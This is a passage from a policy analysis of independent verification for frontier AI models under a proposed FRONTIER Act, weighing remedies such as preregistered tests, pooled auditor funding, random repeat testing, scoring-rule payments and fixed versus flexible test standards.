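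The FRONTIER Act is meant to counter this by revoking a verifier's license if the models it approved turn out to pose unacceptable risks. That threat is weak when harms are rare. A lax verifier whose approvals carried a 2% chance of disaster each year would have an 82% chance of a clean record after ten years. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of willful misconduct.

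### What each remedy would fix and cost

| Remedy | What it would prevent | Main cost or limit | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the test and threshold in advance | Choosing a lenient analysis after seeing the results | The test may be out of date when the model is ready | Argument |
| Assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund | Auditors favoring a client to win more work | Someone has to collect the money and arrange secure access | Analogy: Gujarat, where it was part of a package |
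| Repeating a random sample of tests | False or careless reporting | A second skilled team and more computing power | Analogy: Gujarat, same package |
| A confidential central archive | Results that disappear or change unnoticed | A tempting target for spies; the public has to trust the agency | Argument |
| Mandatory reporting of elicitation effort | Low scores from weak attempts | Details could help attackers, so some must stay secret | Direct that effort changes scores; argument that reporting would improve it |
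| Testing by a public body | The developer's control over the test | Public salaries, recruitment and legal access to models | Direct that it is possible; argument that it would be more accurate |

An archive would reveal abandoned tests only if developers had to register each test before running it. Otherwise a regulator would have the same problem as researchers in New York, who can't tell how many audits employers commissioned but never published.

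Brundage and colleagues suggest that payment could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry-wide levy. They don't recommend a particular one, because there is little evidence on how well they work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes a smaller change that Britain already uses in finance. The regulator can order a review by an independent "skilled person" and the firm pays for it, so the firm can't avoid a review by declining to commission one.

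Repeat checks are good at catching false figures. Suppose a developer misreports 10 of 200 task results, and a second team reruns 40 tasks at random. If each rerun gives a clear answer, the team has a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. But if the first test used poor instructions, repeating it exactly would give the same low score. The second team should therefore also try its own methods on some of the tasks.

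A small check can also encourage honest reporting. Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Elicitability*, study how to pay an unmonitored analyst using trusted data from an independent source. A simple version of the idea is:

payment = fixed fee − k × (reported success rate − success rate in the check)²

An auditor who knows the true rate gets the highest expected payment by reporting it, even if the check is small and noisy, because the noise lowers the expected payment by the same amount whatever the auditor reports. The penalty k has to be large enough to outweigh the reward for a favorable report. Suppose the auditor expects $10,000 of future business for every percentage point by which it understates the danger. The most profitable report is then 5 points too low if k is $10 million, and 50 points too low if k is $1 million.

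A public body could do the repeat tests itself. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they favor private auditors under public oversight. Many of these researchers work for organizations that test or audit AI, which would gain from that arrangement. By their own figures, Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which makes it larger than METR or Apollo Research. A government that can't build such an institute could use private auditors and check a sample of their work.

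### Fixed or flexible test standards

New York City and Colorado show two ways a rule-writer can fail. New York wrote a simple formula and began enforcing its law within two years, but the median-based version can miss large gaps among the highest scorers. Colorado tried to write a more sophisticated test and, more than five years after passing its act, has no test in force. Each is a single case from another field, so applying the lesson to AI relies on analogy.

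A fixed test would become outdated faster in AI than in hiring. The four-fifths rule dates from 1978, and auditors can still calculate a selection rate the same way. A capability test stops being useful once models can complete every task or developers have trained them on the answers. Brundage and colleagues point out that traditional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities can change within months. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues, "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." It favors the FRONTIER Act's approach of licensing competing verifiers that can each improve their methods.

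If verifiers can choose their methods, though, a developer can choose the verifier whose method is most lenient. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to choose their methods, but they warn that overly flexible standards encourage this kind of shopping. Banks with little capital did something similar when they chose less conservative methods from those their regulators accepted. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its license if its methods became obsolete, but an up-to-date method can still be lenient.

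A law could fix the testing procedure while allowing the test itself to change. It could require a minimum number of attempts, a report on how much effort went into eliciting the model's capabilities, and direct delivery of the results to the regulator, while a technical body updated the tasks every year. The developer and its verifier would file the tasks and the threshold before testing each model, so they could change the test for the next model but not after a bad result. Running the old and new tests on the same model would show how their scores compare. Only argument supports this combination, since no regulator is known to have tried it on frontier AI.

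A law could also avoid Colorado's delay by naming a simple default test that applies until the regulator adopts a better one. The FRONTIER Act has no such default. It gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, but a developer's duty to hire one begins at least a year after the department first licenses a verifier that can take on a client. If the department never licensed anyone, the duty would never begin. The bill's separate yearly audit would go ahead without licensed verifiers, but it would check only whether a developer had followed its own framework.
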